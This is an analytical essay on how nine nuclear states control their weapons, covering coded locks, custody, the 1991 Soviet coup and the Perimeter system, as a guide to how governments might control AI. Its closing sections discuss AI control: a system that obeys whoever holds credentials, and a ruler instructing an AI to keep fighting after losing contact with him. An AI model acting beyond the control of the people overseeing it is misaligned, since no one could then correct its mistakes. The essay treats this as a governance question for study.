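None of these theories treats democracy or autocracy as a cause. Arceneaux's second question comes closest, but many autocrats face no serious challenge at home and some elected governments do. He classes Pakistan as threatened under both generals and elected prime ministers. South Africa's apartheid government held elections but excluded most of the population from them. He finds that it kept tight control of its six bombs because it feared for its survival. Assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives.

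Arceneaux therefore agrees with part of the argument from fear, that rulers who feel threatened from within keep tighter control of their weapons. But he does not support the assumption that autocrats feel threatened and elected leaders do not. Anyone applying the argument to AI would need to ask how secure a particular leader feels, which is harder to find out than whether the country holds free elections.

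Specialists disagree about which regimes were under threat. In the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais lists France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union as the nuclear states that went through severe political crises affecting their weapons, and describes South Africa and North Korea as much more stable. Arceneaux codes four of these six the opposite way, counting South Africa and North Korea as threatened but not France or China. In China's case, he argues that the Cultural Revolution left Mao stronger. The two measure slightly different things, since a ruler can fear a crisis that never comes. But Arceneaux's coding of France is hard to defend. His first French period begins in 1960, and in April 1961 four generals tried to overthrow the government. If that counts as a domestic threat, his theory predicts conditional control for France at the time, not the delegative control he finds.

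Arceneaux reports that his theory correctly predicts seven of eight cases, not counting North Korea, where the evidence is too thin. (The eight seem to include France twice.) That is a good score, but the individual histories are more informative, because the theory has five possible paths for eight cases and a few debatable judgments decide which path each country takes. For example, Britain and France faced the same Soviet army, but he treats only France as having a superior enemy nearby, because the English Channel and allied forces stood between Britain and the Soviets.

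### India and Pakistan

India is the clearest evidence against the view that democracies trust their officers. At least until the mid-2000s, its Department of Atomic Energy kept the nuclear cores of the warheads, a defense research agency kept the detonators and other parts, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Arceneaux describes four steps to readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, joining them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister must authorize each step. Former officials also told him about coded locks, but would not give details.

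This was at least as strict as anything the Soviet Union or China did, but it left India less ready to use its weapons. In the late 1980s and 1990s, India expected to need days to prepare one. Until 1998 the air force was the only service that knew anything about the program to build usable weapons, and it had only a marginal role, even though its pilots would have had to drop the bombs. Verghese Koithara, a retired Indian vice admiral, wrote that no other nuclear state had kept its military so far out of its nuclear program.

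In Arceneaux's explanation, India is relatively safe because mountains protect its border with China and its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. Its leaders also had no coup to fear, so the outcome depended on the armed forces' low autonomy, which dates from independence. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, insisted on civilian supremacy, and the new government abolished the post of commander in chief.

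But the Indian military's low autonomy may itself reflect politicians' fear of the army. Admiral Arun Prakash, a former head of the Indian navy, told Arceneaux that politicians centralized control partly because they feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the military too much leverage at home. The argument from fear attributes the same motive to autocrats. India has never had a military coup, possibly because its leaders worried about one from the start. If so, the absence of a visible threat is weak evidence that they did not fear one. In that case, India is strong evidence against regime type as an explanation, but not against fear of one's own officers.

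India's separation is also weakening. Newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and submarines have to carry complete weapons. Officials told Arceneaux that codes and procedures would keep control in civilian hands. Narang is less sure, and thinks India may be moving toward earlier release so that it could strike Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan used them.

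Pakistan also keeps the cores separate from the detonators and the warheads separate from the missiles, but probably over much shorter distances. Analysts think the parts are no more than about ten kilometers apart and perhaps at the same site. The weapons have a lock with a code of twelve letters and digits. Technical teams at the bases can probably bypass it, so that a unit could still fire if it lost contact with headquarters.

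The military reason is the threat from India. In the 1971 war India split Pakistan in two, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. India's army could also reach many of Pakistan's main cities and roads quickly. From 1998, when both countries tested nuclear weapons, India's military budget averaged more than $44 billion a year and Pakistan's about $8 billion. In the 2010s Pakistan began to deploy a short-range nuclear missile, Nasr. Khalid Kidwai, the general who had run Pakistan's nuclear forces, said the missile was meant to deter even a limited Indian attack. Narang suggests that once these missiles are in the field, each brigadier with a battery may have his own "redline" for nuclear use, giving Pakistan ten instead of one.

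India and Pakistan inherited parts of the same colonial army and tested weapons in the same month, which makes them about the best matched pair among the nuclear states. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces, plans to release its nuclear weapons earlier, as the threat explanation predicts. Some analysts think the conventional balance is closer than Pakistan's generals believe, but the country's plans depend on the generals' view.

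Fear of a coup explains the peacetime arrangements less well than it seems to. A ruler who feared a coup should keep warheads away from the army, but in Pakistan the army has them. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the weapons program in 1972 and put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission, but General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977 and took over the program. When Bhutto's daughter Benazir became prime minister in 1988, she had to promise not to change nuclear policy. The president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, withheld the program's secret files from her office and gave them to the military when he left in 1993.

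Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked on Pakistan's nuclear plans, writes that a 2010 act gave the military headquarters and its Strategic Plans Division legal as well as practical authority over nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf. Much of the domestic struggle over control therefore consisted of generals keeping civilians out. The division also screens its staff and separates weapon parts to guard against extremists and thieves, who would be a danger under any government.

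### Britain and France

Britain has never put coded locks on its own nuclear weapons. The Royal Air Force had custody of every part of the early bombs, though it stored the cores in a separate compound on each base. In 1954 the chiefs of staff told Bomber Command that it could get its aircraft ready before the politicians authorized an attack. The crew armed the last British bombs, which the air force withdrew in 1998, by turning a bicycle lock key in a switch.

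Submarines have carried Britain's main nuclear force since 1969. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter telling the captains what to do if they lose contact with the government, and a crew has everything it needs to fire. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence told journalists that a launch required so many people to act together that American-style locks were not relevant.

Britain evidently trusted its officers, and it had been free of military coups for centuries. Arceneaux attributes the outcome to the autonomy of the British services, whose chiefs designed the nuclear arrangements from 1948 onward. Military threat could also explain it, because Soviet missiles could have reached Britain within minutes. Arceneaux objects that the air force had the weapons before anyone thought the bombers were vulnerable, and that Britain did not tighten control when the Soviet Union collapsed. This objection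 is strong for the bombers but weaker for the submarines, because a crew that has lost contact with London cannot receive a code, even in peacetime.

France is the only democracy in which rebel officers tried to get hold of a nuclear device. On the night of April 21, 1961, generals who opposed President Charles de Gaulle's plans for Algerian independence seized power in Algiers. Technicians were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, about a thousand miles to the south in the Sahara. De Gaulle ordered them to bring it forward. General Maurice Challe, a leader of the coup, telephoned the officer in command, General Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels.

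Thiry hesitated for about a day. Soldiers whose loyalty was in doubt were at the site for an exercise, and the civilian scientists urged him to go ahead. An engineer drove the core to the test tower in his own Citroën while a guarded convoy left empty. The device exploded just after six in the morning on April 25, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up, though nobody at Reggan knew that yet. The yield was roughly 1 kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18.

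Tertrais, who reconstructed the events from memoirs and interviews, thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, though fear of capture probably influenced Thiry. Other writers have often described a race to destroy the bomb before rebels could take it. The rebels never sent troops to Reggan. They could not easily have used the device, because it had to be assembled with equipment in the tower and was not built to be moved and detonated elsewhere. Capturing it might still have helped them bargain with Paris, as some people at the site feared.

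If fear of their own officers leads leaders to control nuclear weapons tightly, France after the 1961 coup attempt should be a good example. De Gaulle did concentrate authority. In 1962 he proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he believed sole authority over nuclear weapons required that legitimacy, and partly to protect himself against another coup. The early launch procedures were primitive, and he assumed his commanders would recognize his voice. By 1981 the president had launch codes, but François Mitterrand left them at home in a suit when he took office.

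According to Arceneaux, the French army and air force had operational control of their own short-range nuclear weapons in the Cold War, and submarine captains appear to be able to fire without approval from Paris. Tertrais has argued elsewhere that French control is tighter. If Arceneaux is right, a government that had survived an attempted coup gave its forces complete weapons within a few years because it needed to convince Moscow that an invasion of Western Europe would lead to nuclear war. That would be the best evidence from any of the nine countries that military threat outweighs fear of insiders. But two of the coup's leaders, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, had openly opposed the nuclear program, and the units that worked on it tended to support de Gaulle, so he could distrust much of the army and still trust the men he chose for the bomb.

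### Israel and North Korea

Israel is the case Arceneaux's theory gets wrong. He expected delegative control because Israel won its wars against its neighbors, its government is stable, and its armed forces are very influential. The limited evidence suggests that civilians have custody of the weapons, have kept the military out of nuclear decisions since the program began, and may use coded locks. Most of this evidence comes from Avner Cohen, a historian of the program, who also says that almost nothing about Israeli command and control is public.

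During the 1973 war, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly ordered a check of Israel's nuclear forces, hoping the Americans would notice and send conventional arms. Narang doubts that anyone handed nuclear weapons to the military even then. If the accounts are right, Israel and India were both democracies that kept warheads away from their officers, but only Israel did so while enemy tanks threatened its territory.

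For North Korea, both writers predict strict control in peacetime and rapid delegation in a crisis. Kim Jong Un faces the American and South Korean armies, and his family has long worried about rivals at home. A party military committee probably keeps the warheads, and there is no sign of coded locks. State media have said that only the supreme commander can give the final order. A 2022 law repeated that rule but also provided for retaliation if an enemy attacked the leadership. Arceneaux treats the case as only suggestive, because analysts have had to rely on official statements and on reasoning about what would make sense for Kim to do.

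### The nine states compared

The table covers the states that have nuclear weapons now. The entries for the seven smaller powers come mainly from Arceneaux and Narang, with newer estimates for China. "Superior enemy" means, as it does in Arceneaux, a nearby enemy with a stronger conventional army. The last column gives the date of the best evidence on control, which in several cases is well before 2026.

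| State | Regime | Military threat | Custody | Warheads kept apart in peacetime | Coded locks | Evidence and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | Nuclear attack | Armed forces | No, on long-range missiles | Yes | 1990s; high |
| Russia | Autocracy | Nuclear attack | 12th Main Directorate and the services | No, on long-range missiles; yes for most short-range weapons | Yes on long-range missiles; less certain on others | 1990s; medium |
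| Britain | Democracy | Nuclear attack | Navy | No | No | 2019; high |
| France | Democracy | Superior enemy until 1991 | Armed forces | No | Presidential codes; effect on crews disputed | 2019; medium |
| China | Autocracy (party) | No superior enemy | Separate base under the Central Military Commission | Yes, for nearly all; submarines uncertain | Probably | 2026; medium |
| Israel | Democracy | No superior enemy | Probably civilian | Probably | Possibly | 2010; low |
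| India | Democracy | No superior enemy | Civilian agencies until at least the mid-2000s | Yes, but less so for newer weapons | Probably | 2019; medium |
| Pakistan | Elected government, dominant army (counted as autocracy) | Superior enemy | Army-led division | Yes, by a short distance | Yes, but crews can probably bypass them | 2019; medium |
| North Korea | Autocracy (one family) | Superior enemy | Probably a party committee | Probably | None known | 2019; low |

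Locks do not follow regime type in any obvious way. The two states with no known coded locks are a democracy, Britain, and an autocracy, North Korea. Custody does not clearly follow regime type either, since civilians have held warheads in two democracies and soldiers hold them in the other three. Separation best fits the idea that autocracies are more cautious. By this coding, three of the four autocracies keep their main warheads apart (China, Pakistan and North Korea), and so do two of the five democracies (India and Israel).

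### A test on separation

Three out of four is a larger share than two out of five, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. A test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the probability. Suppose regime type had no effect, and five of the nine states separated their warheads for unrelated reasons. There are 126 ways to choose five states from nine. In 40 of them, exactly three of the five are autocracies, and in another 5 all four autocracies are included. The chance of a pattern at least this favorable to the argument is therefore

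(4 × 10 + 1 × 5) / 126 = 45/126 ≈ 0.36

Chance alone would make autocracies look at least this cautious more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 0.05 before they take a pattern seriously. The strongest possible result for the argument, with every autocracy and no democracy separating its warheads, would have had a probability of 1/126, or about 0.008.

Several of the codings are open to dispute, and the answer moves a good deal when they change.

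| Coding | Autocracies that separate | Democracies that separate | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 45/126 ≈ 0.36 |
| Pakistan counted as a democracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 75/126 ≈ 0.60 |
| China found to keep warheads on its missiles | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 81/126 ≈ 0.64 |
| Israel found not to separate | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 21/126 ≈ 0.17 |
| Russia counted as separating, for its short-range weapons | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 10/84 ≈ 0.12 |
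| Both the Israeli and the Russian changes | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5/126 ≈ 0.04 |
| Israel and North Korea left out | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 13/35 ≈ 0.37 |

Someone who wanted to find an effect could reach a probability of 0.04 by recoding Russia as separating and Israel as not separating, but almost nothing is public about Israel's arsenal. Recoding Russia without the United States would also be hard to justify, because American bombers do not carry nuclear weapons in peacetime either. A coder who counts Russia as separating because of its stored weapons should probably count the United States too. If Israel is still counted as separating, the totals are then four of four autocracies and three of five democracies, and the probability is 10/36, or about 0.28.

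A high p-value doesn't show that regime type has no effect, because a test on nine states would usually miss even a large one. Suppose each autocracy had an 80% chance of separating its warheads and each democracy a 30% chance. With four autocracies and five democracies, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about 29% of the time.

That calculation wrongly treats the nine states as independent. Britain built its force in close cooperation with the United States, Pakistan obtained a Chinese warhead design, and Pakistan's plans are largely a response to India's army. Because the states copy and react to one another, they provide less information than nine independent cases would. The result also depends on the date chosen. In the early 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union both stored warheads or their cores separately, so the same test would have found no difference between them.

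Secrecy can also make the test circular. Narang admits that he and others have often inferred a state's control arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy because the arrangements are hidden. An analyst who enters "probably" in the table by assuming that Kim, as a dictator, must keep the warheads close has already assumed the theory that the data are supposed to test.

The same column doesn't support the military threat view either. If a superior enemy nearby made states keep their weapons ready, Pakistan and North Korea should be the least likely to separate their warheads. Both appear to separate them, compared with three of the other seven states. Arceneaux and Narang can reasonably answer that these two states would reunite their weapons early in a crisis, which their theories predict and a simple rule about threat does not. But nobody outside those governments has observed enough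 of a nuclear crisis there to check this.

Changes within one country are better evidence, because the constitution and much of the military culture stay the same while the threat changes. The Soviet collapse in 1991 is the closest case to an experiment, and its results were mixed. In the 1990s the United States began requiring a code from outside the submarine before its crews could fire, as the threat explanation would predict. Britain had lost the same enemy and operated the same kind of submarine, but it left its crews able to fire on their own.

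## The view that autocratic control protects the ruler and can fail at the top

Coded locks, guarded depots and divided custody restrain people below the top of a government, but not someone who takes over at the top, because he also gains control of the codes and the guards. The view that autocratic control exists mainly to protect the ruler starts from this limit.

On this view, an autocrat watches his officers closely but accepts few checks on himself, because he cares about nuclear dangers only as far as they threaten him. Anyone who seizes his office commands a force trained to obey orders from the top. If the autocrat fears that an enemy will kill him before he can order retaliation, he will loosen the controls, because they no longer protect him.

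A ruler's interests can differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that his missiles will fire automatically if he dies. This deters assassins, cutting the yearly chance that an enemy kills him from 2% to 1%, but it adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch. The arrangement is worth having unless a mistaken launch would be more than ten times as bad as his death. It can hardly be that bad for the ruler, since the worst a nuclear war can do to him is kill him, but for a country of millions it would be far more than ten times as bad as his death.

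### The briefcases at Foros

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the best-documented case of plotters cutting a leader off from his nuclear weapons. Nikolai Sokov reconstructs it in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's book.

From 1983 the Soviet command system included three briefcase terminals, code-named Cheget, held by the country's leader, the defense minister, and the chief of the General Staff. Sokov writes that the leader could use his to raise the alert and, once the early-warning system had detected an American launch, to send the codes that released the launch order. The other two normally let their holders confer with him. They could release a launch order only if the preliminary command had already gone out and the leader's briefcase had then sent no signal for an extended period. Killing the leader would therefore not prevent retaliation, but the rule also gave his subordinates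 more power if they could keep him from using his briefcase.

The plotters included the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. On August 17 they apparently decided to isolate President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea. At 4:32 p.m. the next day the KGB cut his communications. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates testimony that the officers responsible for the briefcase later gave to Russian prosecutors. Three of them were on duty in a guesthouse about a hundred meters from Gorbachev. The senior officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, saw his equipment fail and his television go blank. General Valentin Varennikov, a plotter who commanded the ground forces, told him that this was how things should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew. The KGB general in charge of the leaders'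 bodyguards told Kirillov it was none of his business.

Nobody in Moscow reacted quickly either. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose unit ran the president's link to the nuclear forces, heard about the failure after 5 p.m. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide had damaged the line. The relief crew arrived for work at Foros unaware of the coup, because their lodgings had no radio or television. A border guard officer who turned them away gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern.

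On August 19 Yazov had the briefcase brought to Moscow, with its memory erased. Gorbachev was without control of it for about 73 hours, by Sokov's count. According to the Moscow Times, it was returned in the early hours of August 22, which would make the gap more than 79 hours.

### What the plotters could order

On the morning of August 19, the plotters announced that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and they raised the alert level of the nuclear forces for several hours. Sokov relies on two witnesses for what happened at the bases. Igor Kudrin, a submarine commander, said that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert, so even those moored at the pier were ready to fire. An unnamed navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk said that storage troops loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft, for the first time he could remember, and that crews had to be ready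 to take off within an hour. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but could not stop the order from reaching his own aircraft.

The alert shows that the plotters could reach the forces, but it doesn't show that their briefcases were working. Sokov infers that Yazov or the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, must have used a briefcase to raise the alert. But according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the General Staff could probably order some of the steps toward higher readiness by itself.

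The sources disagree about whether the other two briefcases worked while Gorbachev was silent. Sokov thinks that his silence gave them full powers, though Sokov's own account makes silence only one of two conditions for this. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated both. Boldyrev testified that the whole system stopped working without the president's terminal. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless, but Sokov doubts this. De Andreis and Calogero raise the possibility that Moiseyev had access to all three for a day or two, which is the concentration of power that the system was supposed to prevent.

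The plotters probably could have retaliated if the United States had attacked. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor in the case, concluded that the generals and the KGB had really been in control all along.

A first strike would have been much harder, because it needed orders from both the defense minister and the supreme commander. Yazov, as defense minister, could give one. Vice President Gennady Yanaev could give the other only if officers at the central command post accepted him as Gorbachev's lawful successor. The rules provided a backup briefcase for a successor, but Tsypkin finds no evidence that Yanaev ever received it. Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup.

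The greater danger was probably that the frightened committee in charge, with weapons already on the aircraft, might mistake a false alarm or an ambiguous American move for an attack. Sokov makes this point about the alert, and it holds even if nobody in Moscow wanted a war.

His most important finding is that three officials were enough to take control of the weapons away from the president. The KGB chairman controlled the president's bodyguards and communications, and the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff ran the nuclear command system.

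Requiring three people to act together is less safe than it sounds, because plotters recruit one another. Suppose that in a bad year each official has a 1 in 50 chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all three join is 1 in 125,000. But if the KGB chairman's decision to join raises the chance to 1 in 2 for each of the others, the chance that all three join is 1 in 200. Gorbachev's most senior officials also shared a grievance over a treaty giving the Soviet republics more autonomy, and the coup began two days before he was due to sign it.

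### Repairs after the coup

Russian leaders fixed the weakness that had endangered them personally, so that no single official could both lock the president in his house and cut his telephone lines. In September 1991 the government moved the leaders' bodyguards from the KGB to a separate service under the president. That December Boris Yeltsin, by then the dominant figure in Moscow, put government communications under a separate agency.

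Vladimir Putin partly reversed this. According to Tsypkin's 2004 account, Putin returned electronic eavesdropping and the border troops to the KGB's main successor but put government communications under the Federal Protection Service, which also guards the president. Tsypkin thought it would be hard to cut Putin's telephone lines. It probably would be hard for the main security service, but the head of the Federal Protection Service would again control both the guards and the lines.

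As far as Tsypkin or Sokov could tell, the nuclear command system itself did not change. If the president disappears, the generals are still next in line. The Russian arms control expert Alexei Arbatov proposed giving the chief of the General Staff's briefcase to the prime minister, so that a second civilian would have one, but nobody acted on the idea. These choices fit the view well, because the reforms made the president harder to overthrow without giving anyone outside the military and the presidency a say in how Russia would use the weapons.

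The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. De Andreis and Calogero observe that strict Soviet controls were reassuring only as long as it was clear who was in charge. For some months that was unclear. Officers had sworn loyalty to a state that no longer existed, and several governments wanted their allegiance. Locks and secure depots could not show them which orders were valid. General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded heavy bombers in Ukraine, said that he refused an order to move them to Russia. In January 1992 a conference of officers demanded that the leaders of the new states appear before it, and only two came. Sokov nevertheless found no credible evidence that any nuclear weapon went missing.

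### Perimeter

When one person or a small group controls a government's nuclear weapons, an enemy has a reason to kill them before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union addressed this danger with Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the Russian defense ministry says Perimeter was introduced in 1986, and the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

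In the Perimeter system, a command post launches rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the missile fields, they broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews, so the system still works if ordinary communications are gone and the crews are dead.

Sources disagree mainly about who decides to launch the command rockets. In the original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and it would then fire automatically unless someone stopped it within a set time. RAND still describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, uses Soviet documents to show that the leadership considered an automatic mode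 in the 1980s but never used it. One idea was to turn this mode on in a dangerous period and warn the enemy that it was on.

As built, the system required that the leadership had given permission in advance, that sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and that the reserve command post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Someone at the post would then have had to decide whether to launch. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book by Andrew Imbrie and Ben Buchanan, describes this person as a lowly bunker officer. RAND's description could also fit this arrangement, since a bunker officer would be launching without the national leadership.

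The evidence that Perimeter exists is strong, and the evidence that Soviet leaders kept a person in the system is fairly good. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom that person had. There is no reliable public information about how the system works today. Ryabikhin mentions reports that artificial intelligence software runs it, but calls them unconfirmed.

Perimeter supports only half of the view. Soviet leaders prepared to hand the decision to someone far down the chain if they died. But they rejected the automatic version because they feared that it might be impossible to stop, which suggests that they took the danger of their own mistakes seriously. Two of the system's developers later said it was meant to make such mistakes less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of them as saying that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads." A leader who knows that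 retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether a warning is false. This logic is sound, although the builders of a doomsday system have an obvious interest in describing it this way.

Other Soviet choices support the same conclusion. Podvig reports that the designers of the command system tried to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. The procedures also let leaders wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Leaders might not have responded to a single missile, assuming it was an accident.

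### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea has publicly adopted something close to what the Soviet leadership rejected. Under its law of September 2022, if an attack by hostile forces endangers Kim Jong Un's command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. In joint exercises, American and South Korean forces have practiced killing the North Korean leadership. Under the law, such an attack would bring nuclear retaliation even if it succeeded.

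The trigger is loose because an attack need only put the command system "in danger." The plan could therefore come into force while Kim Jong Un was alive but out of contact, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a communications center. In *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, Ellen Kim warns that automation at lower levels of authority could make a crisis less stable.

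The wording on an automatic strike dates from 2022, although some newspapers presented it as a new policy in May 2026. That month, South Korea's government released North Korea's new constitution. 38 North's *The Leader Gets a Strong Constitution* (2026) explains that Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate a counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, and concludes that this probably put existing plans into writing. The constitution also strengthens Kim's own position. The national assembly can no longer remove him as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body, and he can dismiss the premier and the assembly's president between sessions. The constitution illustrates the view well, since the ruler delegates authority only to cover his own death while removing a formal check on himself.

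The laws are good evidence of what Kim wants his enemies to believe, but they reveal little about what his officers would do. "Automatically" might refer to a machine, a sealed order or a general who gives the order by telephone, and a government that hopes to deter assassins would use the word whichever it had. Under the constitution, Kim only "may" delegate, which fits badly with a strike that needs no decision.

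Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the least certain case. In 1995 United Nations weapons inspectors reported that Iraqi officials said commanders had advance authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War. If this is true, a ruler who distrusted his army gave up control of his most dangerous weapons for the reason the view suggests. But Iraq had denied having a biological weapons program until that year, and its officials had good reason to present the weapons as a last resort. The condition never arose, so nobody can tell whether the orders would have worked as described.

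Fear of losing their leaders has led elected governments to loosen control over nuclear weapons too, as President Eisenhower's advance orders and the sealed letters aboard British submarines show.

### Restraint, and the American president

Nobody launched a nuclear weapon or came close to it in August 1991, which is a strong reply to the alarm about the coup. In *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, written just after the coup, Kramer (1991) argued that taking the codes from Gorbachev made a launch less likely. A Soviet launch needed many steps in exact order, so disrupting the procedure made any use harder, including lawful retaliation. The Bush administration said it had never been concerned about a nuclear threat.

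Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the strategic forces. The blog Vukutu reproduces a Chicago Tribune report that General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the rocket forces, ordered his mobile missiles back to base from the field. American intelligence overheard the order, and Bruce Blair interpreted it as defiance of the coup.

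These men deserve credit, but their restraint is weak evidence that the system was safe. Tsypkin suggests that senior officers doubted the plotters would win and feared the revenge of Gorbachev or Yeltsin. Officers might have been more willing to obey a committee that looked more likely to win. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Gorbachev told the American senator Sam Nunn on September 2 that central control had never been in doubt. Nunn was not reassured, and he later helped create the program under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

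The comparison with the United States is stronger evidence against the view, because the autocracy had more checks at the top on starting a nuclear war than the democracy did. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not, and Ryabikhin writes that in today's Russia permission requires codes from at least two of the three briefcases.

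The Soviet ruler chose the other two men and could replace them, which is a fair point in the view's favor, but Soviet leaders could not always rely on people they had appointed, as Gorbachev learned. Democracy makes a clearer difference to how someone gains and loses power. Voters can replace an American president and Congress can remove one, but neither can act in the few minutes a president may have to respond to a warning of attack. CSIS adds that when one person is in charge, whoever supplies that person's information has enormous influence. An adviser who controls what the president hears could therefore influence a launch decision without stealing the codes.

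### The prediction for AI

For AI, this view predicts that an autocrat would restrict who could give a powerful system orders but would have little reason to let a court, an auditor or an engineer block his own instructions. The argument from fear of insiders also predicts the first restriction. A country could therefore look very careful by most measures of AI controllability and still have no protection from its leader's mistakes.

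An AI system that obeyed anyone with the right credentials would also obey whoever replaced the ruler and obtained them. During the 1991 Soviet coup, the Emergency Committee needed the cooperation of officers, and some refused. Such an AI system would have no officer like Maksimov, who sent the missiles back to base. Soviet engineers had already moved partway toward this kind of control, since the top leadership could bypass the lower ranks and fire land-based missiles directly. In the Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), specialists argued that this centralized, automated system had been at risk during the coup.

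A ruler who feared assassination might go further and instruct an AI system to keep fighting if it lost contact with him. He would then give up control of the system when a mistake would be hardest to correct. The Soviet leadership considered a similar arrangement with Perimeter and rejected it, so the view's assumption that every autocrat will do this is wrong. It is also wrong to expect a democracy to do much better merely because it holds elections, since the United States has left so much nuclear authority with one person.

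## Whether the control of nuclear weapons is a sound guide to the control of AI

The nuclear record can help forecast how governments will control AI only if the measures that keep warheads under control have workable counterparts for AI and leaders face a similar trade-off between control and usefulness. If either condition fails, a government could be strict with its warheads and lax with its AI without being inconsistent.

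### Earlier uses of the comparison

Before the current AI boom, Feaver and Geers (2017) asked in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* whether the American practice of giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons could be a model for cyber conflict. They found three similarities: nuclear and cyber attacks can come very fast, they can surprise the defender, and they involve technology that few political leaders understand. Each is a reason to let subordinates act without waiting for orders.

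Speed may be an even bigger problem in cyber conflict. A cyberattack often does its damage before a commander can collect evidence and prepare a response, so Feaver and Geers thought the authority to respond might have to go to software instead of an officer.

They also found that the comparison fails in two ways. Defenders can tell where a ballistic missile came from, but they often cannot tell who is behind a cyberattack. When malicious code got into US Central Command's networks in 2008, the Pentagon suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be sure which one, and it banned USB flash drives as part of its response. Cyberattacks also do far less harm than nuclear weapons, so in the authors' view they do not pose the always/never dilemma. They concluded that advance authority made more sense for blocking a cyberattack than for retaliating.

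If leaders think the worst harm from a badly controlled AI system would be comparable to an ordinary cyberattack, they will probably tolerate many failures, as they do with hacking. The nuclear record is therefore a useful guide only for AI systems whose failure they would regard as a catastrophe. Feaver and Geers's chapter can't be used to compare autocracies with democracies, because its nuclear evidence was almost entirely American. They named comparison with other countries as a priority for later research.

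In 2013 members of an online forum discussed whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by outsiders. The case for optimism was that AI would give visible warnings, that leaders would respond with precautions, and that the precautions would work. The discussion drew on the history of PALs from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, including the Joint Chiefs' argument that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The question came from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, who answered "probably not" in a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*.

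The history of PALs supports the first two steps of the optimistic case. Politicians saw the danger before anyone had seized a weapon, and Kennedy ordered locks about 18 months after the committee's inspection. The precautions went less well, since the Minuteman force had no working lock until 1977. Locking weapons was also an easier problem than controlling AI, because the physicist Harold Agnew could bring an early version of the lock to a hearing.

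Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the nuclear comparison but admit it is imperfect. They argue that the stakes are comparable, that nuclear arms control is the longest record of rival superpowers learning to verify agreements, and that AI researchers already have some intuition for ideas like deterrence. That familiarity makes the comparison convenient but doesn't show that it is sound. The record of verified agreements is useful for negotiating with a rival, but controlling one's own systems is a separate problem.

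### Matching the safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model, so the weights are roughly equivalent to a warhead and the computers to a missile. On that basis, most nuclear safeguards have a recognizable counterpart in AI control.

| Nuclear safeguard | Nearest AI counterpart | Protection against thieves and disloyal insiders | Protection against the system itself |
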